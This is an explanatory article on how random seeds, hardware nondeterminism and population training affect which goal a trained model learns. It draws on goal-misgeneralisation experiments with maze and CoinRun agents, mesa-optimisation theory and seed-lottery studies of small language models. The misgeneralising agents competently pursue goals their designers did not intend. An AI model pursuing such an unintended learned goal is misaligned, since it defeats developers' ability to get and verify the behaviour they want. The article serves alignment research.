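# How far training randomness and search populations determine a trained model's goals

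## What is a learned goal, and which parts of training are left to chance?

A machine-learning model's learned goal is whatever it competently pursues after training, as shown by its choices when candidate goals conflict. Developers choose a training objective, which is a reward to raise or a loss (a measure of error) to lower, rather than writing the goal into the model. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the model does well on that objective. One complete training of a model is called a training run. Many steps of a run depend on random draws, so two runs with the same objective can produce models that score similarly but pursue different goals.

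*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case. In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers trained an agent in computer-generated mazes, rewarding it only for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then put it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem instead. In 102 trials where the red line didn't block the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

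The reward function contained no mistake. In training the target was always both yellow and a line, so an agent seeking yellow things and an agent seeking lines would have earned the same score. The two goals led to different behavior only in the test mazes, which were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations in training. The preference for yellow must have come from some other part of the training process. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the designer wanted an agent that seeks yellow things.

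### Reading a goal off behaviour

Attributing a goal to an agent requires measuring its competence and preference separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this in a simplified version of the maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by the share of test mazes in which the agent reached a given object before the other. When they made one object invisible, they found that an agent heading for the visible object crossed the invisible one by accident about a fifth of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

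Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, outside training, of a goal the designer did not intend. Competence distinguishes it from a simple breakdown. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and its behaviour revealed no goal. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle, collecting repeated penalties. Goal misgeneralisation differs from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designer wants, though *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can suffer from both.

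Langosco and colleagues also put the idea into mathematical form. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system did in its environment. One hypothesis is that the system was an agent optimising some reward function R. The rival hypothesis is that it was a "device", which follows a fixed policy d without aiming at anything. Weighting each reward function and each policy by its prior plausibility η gives the probability of the trajectory under either hypothesis:

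$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories there. When the researchers moved the target in a small grid, a policy that still walked to the target's old position counted as an agent with probability 0.9999. A policy that got stuck when they moved its starting point had a probability of 0.07. They could compute these probabilities because they considered only reward functions of the form "reach this square". They concede that in larger environments the prior is hard to choose and the computation soon becomes intractable, which is why most experiments rely on contrived choices like the one between line and gem.

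An agent's behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. In another of their experiments, on the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent might have learned to move right or to reach the end wall, and its behaviour fit both goals until the researchers made the wall permeable. It then ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. A claim about which goal an agent learned is therefore justified only relative to the alternatives that researchers have tested.

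### Goals inside the model

The behavioural definition also leaves out what happens inside the model. Shah and colleagues state that theirs requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an "optimiser" by its internal process, as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because only its designer performed a search.

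The training procedure is an optimiser in this sense, and Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective its base objective. Training may also produce a model that itself runs a search. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below") and its search criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers do not specify the mesa-objective, which is one that happened to produce good performance in training. Suppose that every door in an agent's training mazes is red and that the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An internal objective that assigns 1 to reaching anything red would work equally well until the agent met a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Once training is over, the reward no longer influences what the agent does, because a finished model's actions depend only on its own workings.

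They use "behavioural objective" for what an observer could infer from behaviour alone, and this is the closest match to "learned goal" as used here. Even a bottle cap trivially has a behavioural objective, so the term is informative only for systems that show competence and face real alternatives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goals inside a model more broadly. Its "internally-represented goals" include both explicitly learned reward models and looser representations that play a similar role. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents have either, and point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation. If a change of seed alters which object an agent seeks, that is evidence about its behavioural objective, but it does not establish that the agent contains an objective.

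### Why the training objective leaves the goal open

Underspecification is the condition in which many different models satisfy the training objective equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a whole family of solutions. In their notation a model f has an expected loss on the training distribution P,

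$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

and F* is the set of models whose loss is close to the lowest attainable. Developers usually check a model on fresh examples from the same distribution, and every member of F* passes that check. If the training procedure responds to nothing else, it returns an arbitrary member of the set.

They contrast this with structural failure, where the training data favor a flawed solution. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so any model that did as well as possible on those data had to use them, and retraining would have reproduced the fault. Faults due to underspecification vary between training runs, so a developer can look for them by retraining with only the random seed changed. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland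 and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the idea of underspecification to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. They argue that most current alignment methods work by shaping the data a model learns from, and that the data determine its internal structure only indirectly. Good scores therefore don't show which of the available solutions the model has reached.

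Inductive bias is a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour stand-in goals that rest on simpler features than the intended goal or that bring reward more often. These biases can differ between parts of one system. Their CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, while the actor kept running to the right.

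According to Shah and colleagues, which of several equally good models a run produces depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting weights. A strong bias should lead nearly every run to the same goal, perhaps one the developer never wanted but could learn to expect. If the bias is weak or evenly balanced, small random differences can decide which goal the model learns. Underspecification therefore allows chance to affect the goal, but how much it does so has to be measured case by case. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek, with far more runs, found that the seed alone could change an agent's preference.

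### What the developer, the seed and the hardware each set

The random seed is the number a program uses to compute its seemingly random draws. The same seed, software and hardware produce the same draws. The table groups the parts of a training run by what determines them.

| Ingredient | What sets it | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Data or environments | Developer | The situations the model learns from |
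| Reward or loss | Developer | The score that training improves |
| Architecture and training method | Developer | The range of possible models, and much of the inductive bias |
| Order of stages | Developer | What the model has already learned when a new stage begins |
| Starting weights | Seed | The point from which training sets out |
| Order of the data | Seed | Which examples the model meets together, and when |
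| Data augmentation and dropout | Seed | Random changes to examples; random switching-off of parts of the network |
| Exploration | Seed | The random actions through which an agent discovers rewards |
| Generated levels and chance events | Seed | The particular mazes or games an agent meets |
| Order of arithmetic on the chip | Neither, by default | Tiny rounding differences |

Some of the developer's choices, such as episode length, affect the goal without looking like choices about goals. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training, and in longer tests they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes did not do this.

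A training run may have several random seeds, even when people call them "the seed". Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave separate seeds to the sources of randomness in an agent learning the Atari game Breakout, so that they could vary one while holding the rest fixed. Their agent at first acted entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to a tenth over the first million frames. Since an agent learns from the results of its own actions, the seed for this random exploration also affects its training data. For image classifiers, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) lists three seeded sources (starting weights, data order and augmentation) and reports that fixing all three makes training exactly repeatable. If an experiment changes these sources together,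 we cannot tell which one mattered. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, for example, one seed set both the starting weights and the levels.

Runs with the same seed are identical only if everything else stays the same, as *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, and ordinary hardware often breaks this condition. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 gives 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1010. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits long sums into thousands of parallel pieces and can combine them in a different order each time. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with all other randomness removed were identical on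 a conventional processor, but on a GPU their weights diverged within 100 steps. Nagarajan and colleagues found that GPU arithmetic alone gave their agents' final scores a relative standard deviation of 12.41%, but they trained only five agents per condition and did not measure the agents' goals.

This source of randomness has no seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, could only switch it off, which slowed the software library they tested by about 15%. Even then, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or types of machine, according to *Reproducibility* (2026), the official documentation of the training library PyTorch. Developers can still control the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic low-level routines for training a large language model, with what its developers call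 minimal loss of speed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that outsiders can recompute any training step, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware. They did this by fixing the order of the sums and computing each random draw directly from the seed and a position number.

Controlling the randomness makes a run repeatable, but the developer still cannot foresee its result. A developer who chooses seed 7 over seed 8 does not know what goal either will produce until both models have been trained and tested. In that sense, even a deterministic run leaves the goal partly to chance.

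### Populations of models

Developers can also train many models at once and let them compete. Population-based training gives each model a fitness score and replaces weak models with altered copies of strong ones. The alterations are random, and selection determines which of them last. An agent in such a population may learn from an internal reward that differs from the fitness score. Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy with biological evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes yet produced humans, some of whom decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy will not hold up under intense scrutiny. One difference is that a developer can test the models in a population and intervene.

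Two questions follow. How much does chance, in single runs or in populations, reduce the developer's control over the learned goal? And can the developer benefit from chance by training several models, finding out what each one pursues, and keeping the one with the wanted goal?

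## How does a different random seed lead to a different model?

The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The differences between seeds may persist in the finished models, or training may remove them. A model with only two weights shows how either can happen.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model gives each object a score and picks the object with the highest one. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for yellow objects, x₂ is 1 for lines, and both are otherwise 0. As in the maze experiments, every target in training is both yellow and a line. If a target should score 1, the loss is

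$$L=\tfrac12\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2 .$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 satisfy this objective perfectly, so it leaves the model underspecified. The weights matter in a test that offers a yellow gem, which scores w₁, and a red line, which scores w₂.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The step is the slope of the loss times a number η, the learning rate. Here the slope is the same for both weights:

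$$w_i \leftarrow w_i-\eta\,(w_1+w_2-1), \qquad i=1,2.$$

Both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. If the seed starts them at 0.4 and 0, they end at 0.7 and 0.3 and the model picks the gem. A seed that swapped the starting values would produce a model that picks the line. If the weights instead start at 0.004 and 0, they end at 0.502 and 0.498. The model still picks the gem, but slight noise in the inputs could reverse the choice.

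A second layer changes this result. Two layers multiply a signal by two weights in turn, and if those weights are equal, the overall weight is a square. Let w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and let training adjust u₁ and u₂. A step is now

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i\,\bigl[\,1-2\eta\,(u_1^2+u_2^2-1)\,\bigr].$$

Each step multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant. If u₁ starts twice as large as u₂, then w₁ ends four times as large as w₂, at 0.8 against 0.2, however small the starting values are. For example, starting values of 0.002 and 0.001 give overall weights that differ by only three millionths, and training widens that gap to 0.6. If the seed draws u₁ and u₂ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 59% of seeds produce a model with a weight of 0.8 or more on one feature, and it is equally likely to be either feature. Narrowing the bell curve doesn't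 change these probabilities.

So far the two features have been interchangeable. If yellow is more salient, so that it enters the linear model's score as 2 instead of 1, w₁ takes steps twice as large as those of w₂. From a start near zero, the weights end close to 0.4 and 0.2. The gem then scores about 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the line about 0.2, whatever the seed, because the model has an inductive bias towards the more salient feature.

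In the squared model the bias compounds. The growth rate of u₁ is twice that of u₂, so with small steps u₁/u₂² stays constant. Even if the seed gives the line a head start, with u₁ at 0.01 and u₂ at 0.02, training ends with the gem scoring 0.97 and the line 0.03. The line wins only if u₁ starts below u₂², which for u₂ = 0.02 means a head start of more than 50 to 1. If the starting values come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than 2 seeds in 100 give the line a large enough lead. If yellow enters the score as 1.1 rather than 2, a head start of 1.5 to 1 is enough. In this model, then, chance often decides which feature wins when the two are almost equally salient, but seldom when their salience clearly differs.

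### How small differences grow

The squared model preserves ratios, so changing u₁ by one part in ten million would barely change the final weights. Real networks are far more sensitive. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then repeated the run with every source of randomness held fixed, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data (an epoch), 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 points after three.

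Both models finished at about 90% accuracy, but models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models, changing one bit of a randomly chosen weight in each. On average, two of these models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. The figures were also close for a small language model, at 17.7% after one-bit changes and 17.4% with all sources varying. On MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, one-bit changes produced about half as much disagreement as full variation (0.30% versus 0.56%).

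The linear models in these experiments behaved like the linear toy model. One-bit changes altered none of their test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) made the final accuracies vary. A deep network multiplies weights together, so a change to one weight alters the next update of many others, and those altered weights change the updates after that. This explains why starting weights, data order and chip arithmetic all had about the same effect. Each disturbs the weights slightly, and training enlarges the disturbance to a similar final size. A developer who fixes the starting weights but lets the arithmetic vary therefore removes very little of the variation.

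### When two runs part for good

Two networks can have different weights and still be close relatives. One way to find out is to blend them, giving each weight a value somewhere between its values in the two networks. If the loss stays low for every blend, the networks lie in the same low-loss region. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. For finished weights θ and θ′, the height of the barrier is

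$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\ell\bigl(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\bigr)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta').$$

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used a version of this test that measures error instead of loss. They trained two copies of a network from identical starting weights, with different data orders and different random changes to the images. For every network except a small one for handwritten digits, some blends of the two copies did no better than random guessing. They then trained a single network for a while before copying it, and looked for how much of this shared training was needed for the copies to end up with no barrier between them.

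That point came early in training. On CIFAR-10, it came after 3% of training for a network called ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it came after 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 tests and gave every copy a full-length training run after the split. The results were indistinguishable, so the copies stayed together because of the state the network had reached, not because they lacked time to drift apart.

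In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive training is to small changes in a network's weights, without the continuing randomness of the data. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier between the two copies. Only 0.5% of the way through, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes of about a tenth of the network's starting scale still had an effect.

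Some differences between networks are superficial, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights without changing what the network computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers stayed as high as before, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might have found a hidden similarity. Developers can reduce the sensitivity by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, using more examples per step, or making the network wider and shallower. Even a combination of these measures did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the very start.

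Randomness can still change the finished model after early training has settled its region. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the randomness differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if it had differed from the start. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them processed the same images somewhat differently. These findings are consistent with early randomness selecting a region and later randomness selecting a model within it. None of these experiments measured a goal, so they don't show whether an agent's preference is fixed along with the region or can still change afterwards.

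Most language models are first pretrained at length on general data, then fine-tuned more briefly for a particular use. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than newly started ones, but longer pretraining did not always add stability. They fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints (saved copies) at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint was the least stable, with the highest barriers. They suggest that the model had adapted too closely to its pretraining data. When they fine-tuned a newer language model, OLMo, on mathematics problems, it also became less stable with longer pretraining.

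### Does training erase the starting point?

If small differences grow, starting weights should leave a lasting mark. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found that this depends on the training method. They multiplied the random starting weights of image classifiers by scales from 0.1 to 2.5 and asked how much the scale still mattered at the end. For a training procedure R of K steps, a set of scales Σ and a performance measure m such as test accuracy, they define the remaining memory as

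$$\mathrm{Mem}=\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[m(A_{R,K}(\sigma,s))\bigr]-\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[m(A_{R,K}(\sigma,s))\bigr],$$

where A is the resulting model and the average runs over seeds s.

With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and 128 examples per step, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks classified more than 99.5% of their training images correctly at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points across scales. A standard, well-tuned setup eliminated this variation by combining a high learning rate with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights towards zero.

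Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a network of two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² constant, much as the toy models above keep a difference or a ratio constant. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks this quantity in proportion to e^(−2λt), and finite steps and Adam disturb it in other ways. The time needed to erase the starting scale therefore depends on accumulated totals rather than on the number of epochs:

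$$T_{\rm SGD}=\frac1b\sum_{k<K}\eta_k^2,\qquad T_{L_2}=\lambda\sum_{k<K}\eta_k,\qquad T_{\rm adapt}=\sum_{k<K}\eta_k .$$

In these formulas, b is the number of examples per step and η_k is the learning rate at step k. The totals apply, in order, to plain gradient descent, weight decay, and adaptive methods such as Adam. A spread of 17.4 points remained when the total for weight decay was about 0.94, but the spread was below one point when the total was about 4.7. The formulas come from simplified networks, and the researchers present them as a guide to their experiments rather than a theorem about deep networks.

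Training methods such as Adam and weight decay can remove the influence of the starting weights' scale and still leave the finished model dependent on the seed. Das and colleagues varied that scale, but their measure averages over seeds, so it cannot detect differences between them. In the squared toy model, the final weights don't depend on the starting scale, but they depend entirely on the ratio between u₁ and u₂ set by the seed. Weight decay would not change this ratio, because it shrinks both weights by the same factor. Adam would change it, but the toy model is a poor guide to what Adam does in a deep network. Kwok and colleagues found that both Adam and weight decay made their image classifiers more sensitive to small early changes.

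Evidence from language models suggests that the seed leaves a lasting trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random starting weights already give a model preferences for certain tokens, the pieces of text that it reads and writes. These preferences remain detectable at any later stage of training, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the seed. The signal is faint enough that a simple average does not cleanly separate related models from unrelated ones. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a passage when the models differed only in their starting weights or only in their data order. Across six tests between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens of training, the models' behaviour converged. A seed can therefore leave a detectable trace in models that behave almost identically, at least on ordinary text.

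### The representation lottery

Models that behave alike on ordinary data can also differ in ways that appear only after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The models learned about 5,175 cities from statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. The statements came from seven geometric tasks, and none gave a real city's coordinates. To do well, a model had to build something like a map in its representation, the pattern of internal numbers that stands for each city.

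The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. The researchers counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, because models with no information about how the groups relate had scored as high as 0.20.

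The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but the test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 of the 278 runs generalised by this standard, and only 15 reached 0.30. Runs with lower pretraining loss tended to generalise somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41), but loss was of little use for finding the best runs, since the 27 runs with the lowest loss included just 2 of the best 15. Accuracy on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning was no better a guide, since the median run reached 0.89 and many runs that did well there failed on the mixed groups.

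Yang and Park also tested whether the small differences in loss could explain the result. They fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same loss. The scores still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453, and their correlation with the finished models' scores was 0.84. The ranking of the seeds was therefore largely set before pretraining ended.

These scores measure competence rather than preference, so a low score is not evidence that a model was pursuing a different goal. The experiment is still relevant to learned goals because it shows that chance in one stage of training can determine how a model generalizes what it learns in the next stage.

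#### Which seed matters?

Fine-tuning also has a random seed, which might have caused the spread. To test this, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. Differences between pretrained models accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the scores. That is probably too high as a general estimate, because they chose the seven models to cover the whole range from bad to good. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten fine-tuning runs each, the share was 73.6%. The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the threshold, some of which generalised with one data order and failed with another.

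The pretraining seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data. To separate the two, the researchers combined the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, which required 90 new pretraining runs. Starting weights from high-scoring seeds did not do well with most data orders, so good starting weights alone were not enough. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, while the two seeds it came from had originally scored 0.30 and 0.25.

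Each combination had only one run, so the experiment cannot measure this interaction precisely. It does suggest that a developer can't rely on lucky starting weights to work again with reshuffled data. In the toy model, the starting weights alone decided the outcome, but every training step used the same example, so there was no data order for them to interact with.

#### Testing for a cause

To test whether a model's representations affect its score or merely correlate with it, Yang and Park changed the representations directly. In one experiment, they supplied the true coordinates of every city to the model's internal layers throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong location, the score stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry and not merely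 from having a fixed label for each city.

They also copied the representation of a good run, the "teacher", into a poor one. Distillation is the general name for training one model to imitate another. Here the training added a penalty for any difference between the two models' internal numbers h₅ after the fifth of six layers:

$$\mathcal L_{\rm RD}(\theta)=\bigl\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\rm teacher})\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

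The poor model trained with this penalty, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to match the teacher's next-token predictions instead. They did this with two poor runs and with a third model whose pretraining data had never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

| Treatment | First poor run | Second poor run | Model with separated groups |
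|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Matching the teacher's predictions | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Matching the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Matching predictions made the models behave more like the teacher on the pretraining text, but it did not make them generalise better after fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the effect comes from the representation, and it shows that a test of behaviour can miss a difference that affects later generalisation. The researchers had to keep copying the representation during fine-tuning. When they copied it only beforehand and then fine-tuned the first poor run without the penalty, its score reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13.

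The order of training also matters for models with separated groups. Yang and Park gave other models of this type the missing statements after initial pretraining, but none of the 25 resulting runs generalised. Copying a teacher's representation, however, did lead to generalisation.

Runs with poor representations still learn the fine-tuning task, but Yang and Park found that the weights in these runs changed more during fine-tuning. They suspected that these runs were fitting the examples by rebuilding their representations, so they fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty on rapid changes to each model's own representation. Accuracy on the familiar kind of example, which had been high in most runs, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and separated the runs that generalised from the rest quite reliably. In this setting, a developer could use the penalty to look for good runs without any examples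 of the mixed groups.

As a further check, 274 of the runs served as teachers for a single poor model. The better a teacher had done under the penalty, the more the poor model gained (a correlation of 0.70). A smaller test with 29 teachers found no such link between the gains and the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can damage a useful representation, so a run's score does not always reflect what it learned in pretraining.

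#### How far the result reaches

The main experiments use an artificial world and six-layer models. Yang and Park repeated part of the work on Pythia, a family of public language models with ten runs at each size that differ only in their seeds. They fine-tuned the models on facts about where invented people live and which country each city is in, then asked which country a person lives in, using people for whom the models had never seen that question. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million.

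Copying a strong run's representation into the weakest of the smaller models raised its score from 0.222 to 0.403. A control that kept the model close to its own original representation reached 0.256. The larger models gave similar results, but only when the researchers copied deep layers and used a mild penalty. Copying shallower layers added little or nothing, and a stronger penalty made results worse.

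The Pythia tests support the claim that representations can carry the effect of a seed. They are weaker evidence of how large the lottery is in real language models, because they cover only ten seeds per model size and one invented task. Even in the artificial world, copying a representation brought the poor runs to about 0.28, far below the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates. Yang and Park could not identify what makes a representation good, and they do not know whether the lottery persists in much larger models.

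## Can the seed alone change what a model pursues?

In Yang and Park's experiments, the seed changed how well a model handled a new task. To show that a seed can change a model's goal, we need two runs that are equally competent but choose differently when goals conflict. Maze agents provide the most direct test. Experiments on language rules are less directly about goals, but they show more clearly how outcomes split when runs differ only by chance.

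### How much the training levels settle

Langosco and colleagues found that agents behaved consistently across several seeds, while changes to the training levels had a large effect. They trained agents in CoinRun, varying how often the coin appeared at a random place instead of at the right-hand end. They tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often each missed the coin and ran to the end.

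An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin still had some influence on them. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misses, and raising that percentage reduced them further.

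Misgeneralization was harder to correct in a maze environment than in CoinRun. Agents trained in mazes where cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brought an agent close to the cheese, whereas a randomly placed coin in CoinRun could be far from the end of the level.

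An agent can also learn a stand-in goal that matches the reward only loosely. In a game called Keys and Chests, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used the same game and checked that low scores came from competent key-gathering rather than a general loss of ability. Its test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had more than it could use.

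Consistent behaviour across a few seeds shows that an outcome is common, but it does not rule out rarer ones. If one run in ten led to a different preference, there would be a 59% chance that none of five runs showed it.

### A hundred agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the yellow-line maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They had noticed a flaw in the original, where the software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 large mazes, this made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only a fifth of the time. An agent that went for the yellow gem might not have seen the red line.

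Their version used small mazes without dead ends, so an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours. These changes cut the computing time for a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. In each condition they trained 100 agents for 10 million steps, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. The standard error of an agent's measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain large differences between agents. As before, an agent had a full preference if it reached one object first in 80% of levels.

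The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but remained competent. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When it was blue, they went for the gem and some became less competent.

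#### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid. Both earn the same reward, so the seed can determine which one the agent learns to use.

In the test, this choice affects which objects the agent sees. A green line on a black background does not appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid sees only the yellow gem and goes to it. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects, and the line looks exactly as the target did in training. With a red line, the roles of the two grids are reversed.

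The red and green lines did not produce similar splits in the first experiment, so this explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three grids. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike.

They also gave these agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both grids. In a regression, an agent's preference between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference in the original choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

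That leaves 44% unexplained, and some of it does not fit the account. The agent trained with seed 8894 preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent using only the green grid could not have seen the red line. The researchers suggest that this agent had learned about both shape and colour and gave shape more weight.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. Since the seed could not affect which grid the agents used, the researchers expected them to agree. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly. The researchers could not explain this result, which suggests that the seed affects how agents weigh shape against colour as well as which grid they use.

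#### One agent in 512

To look for rarer outcomes, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids and so allows more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and competence for each pair. Only one agent, with seed 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

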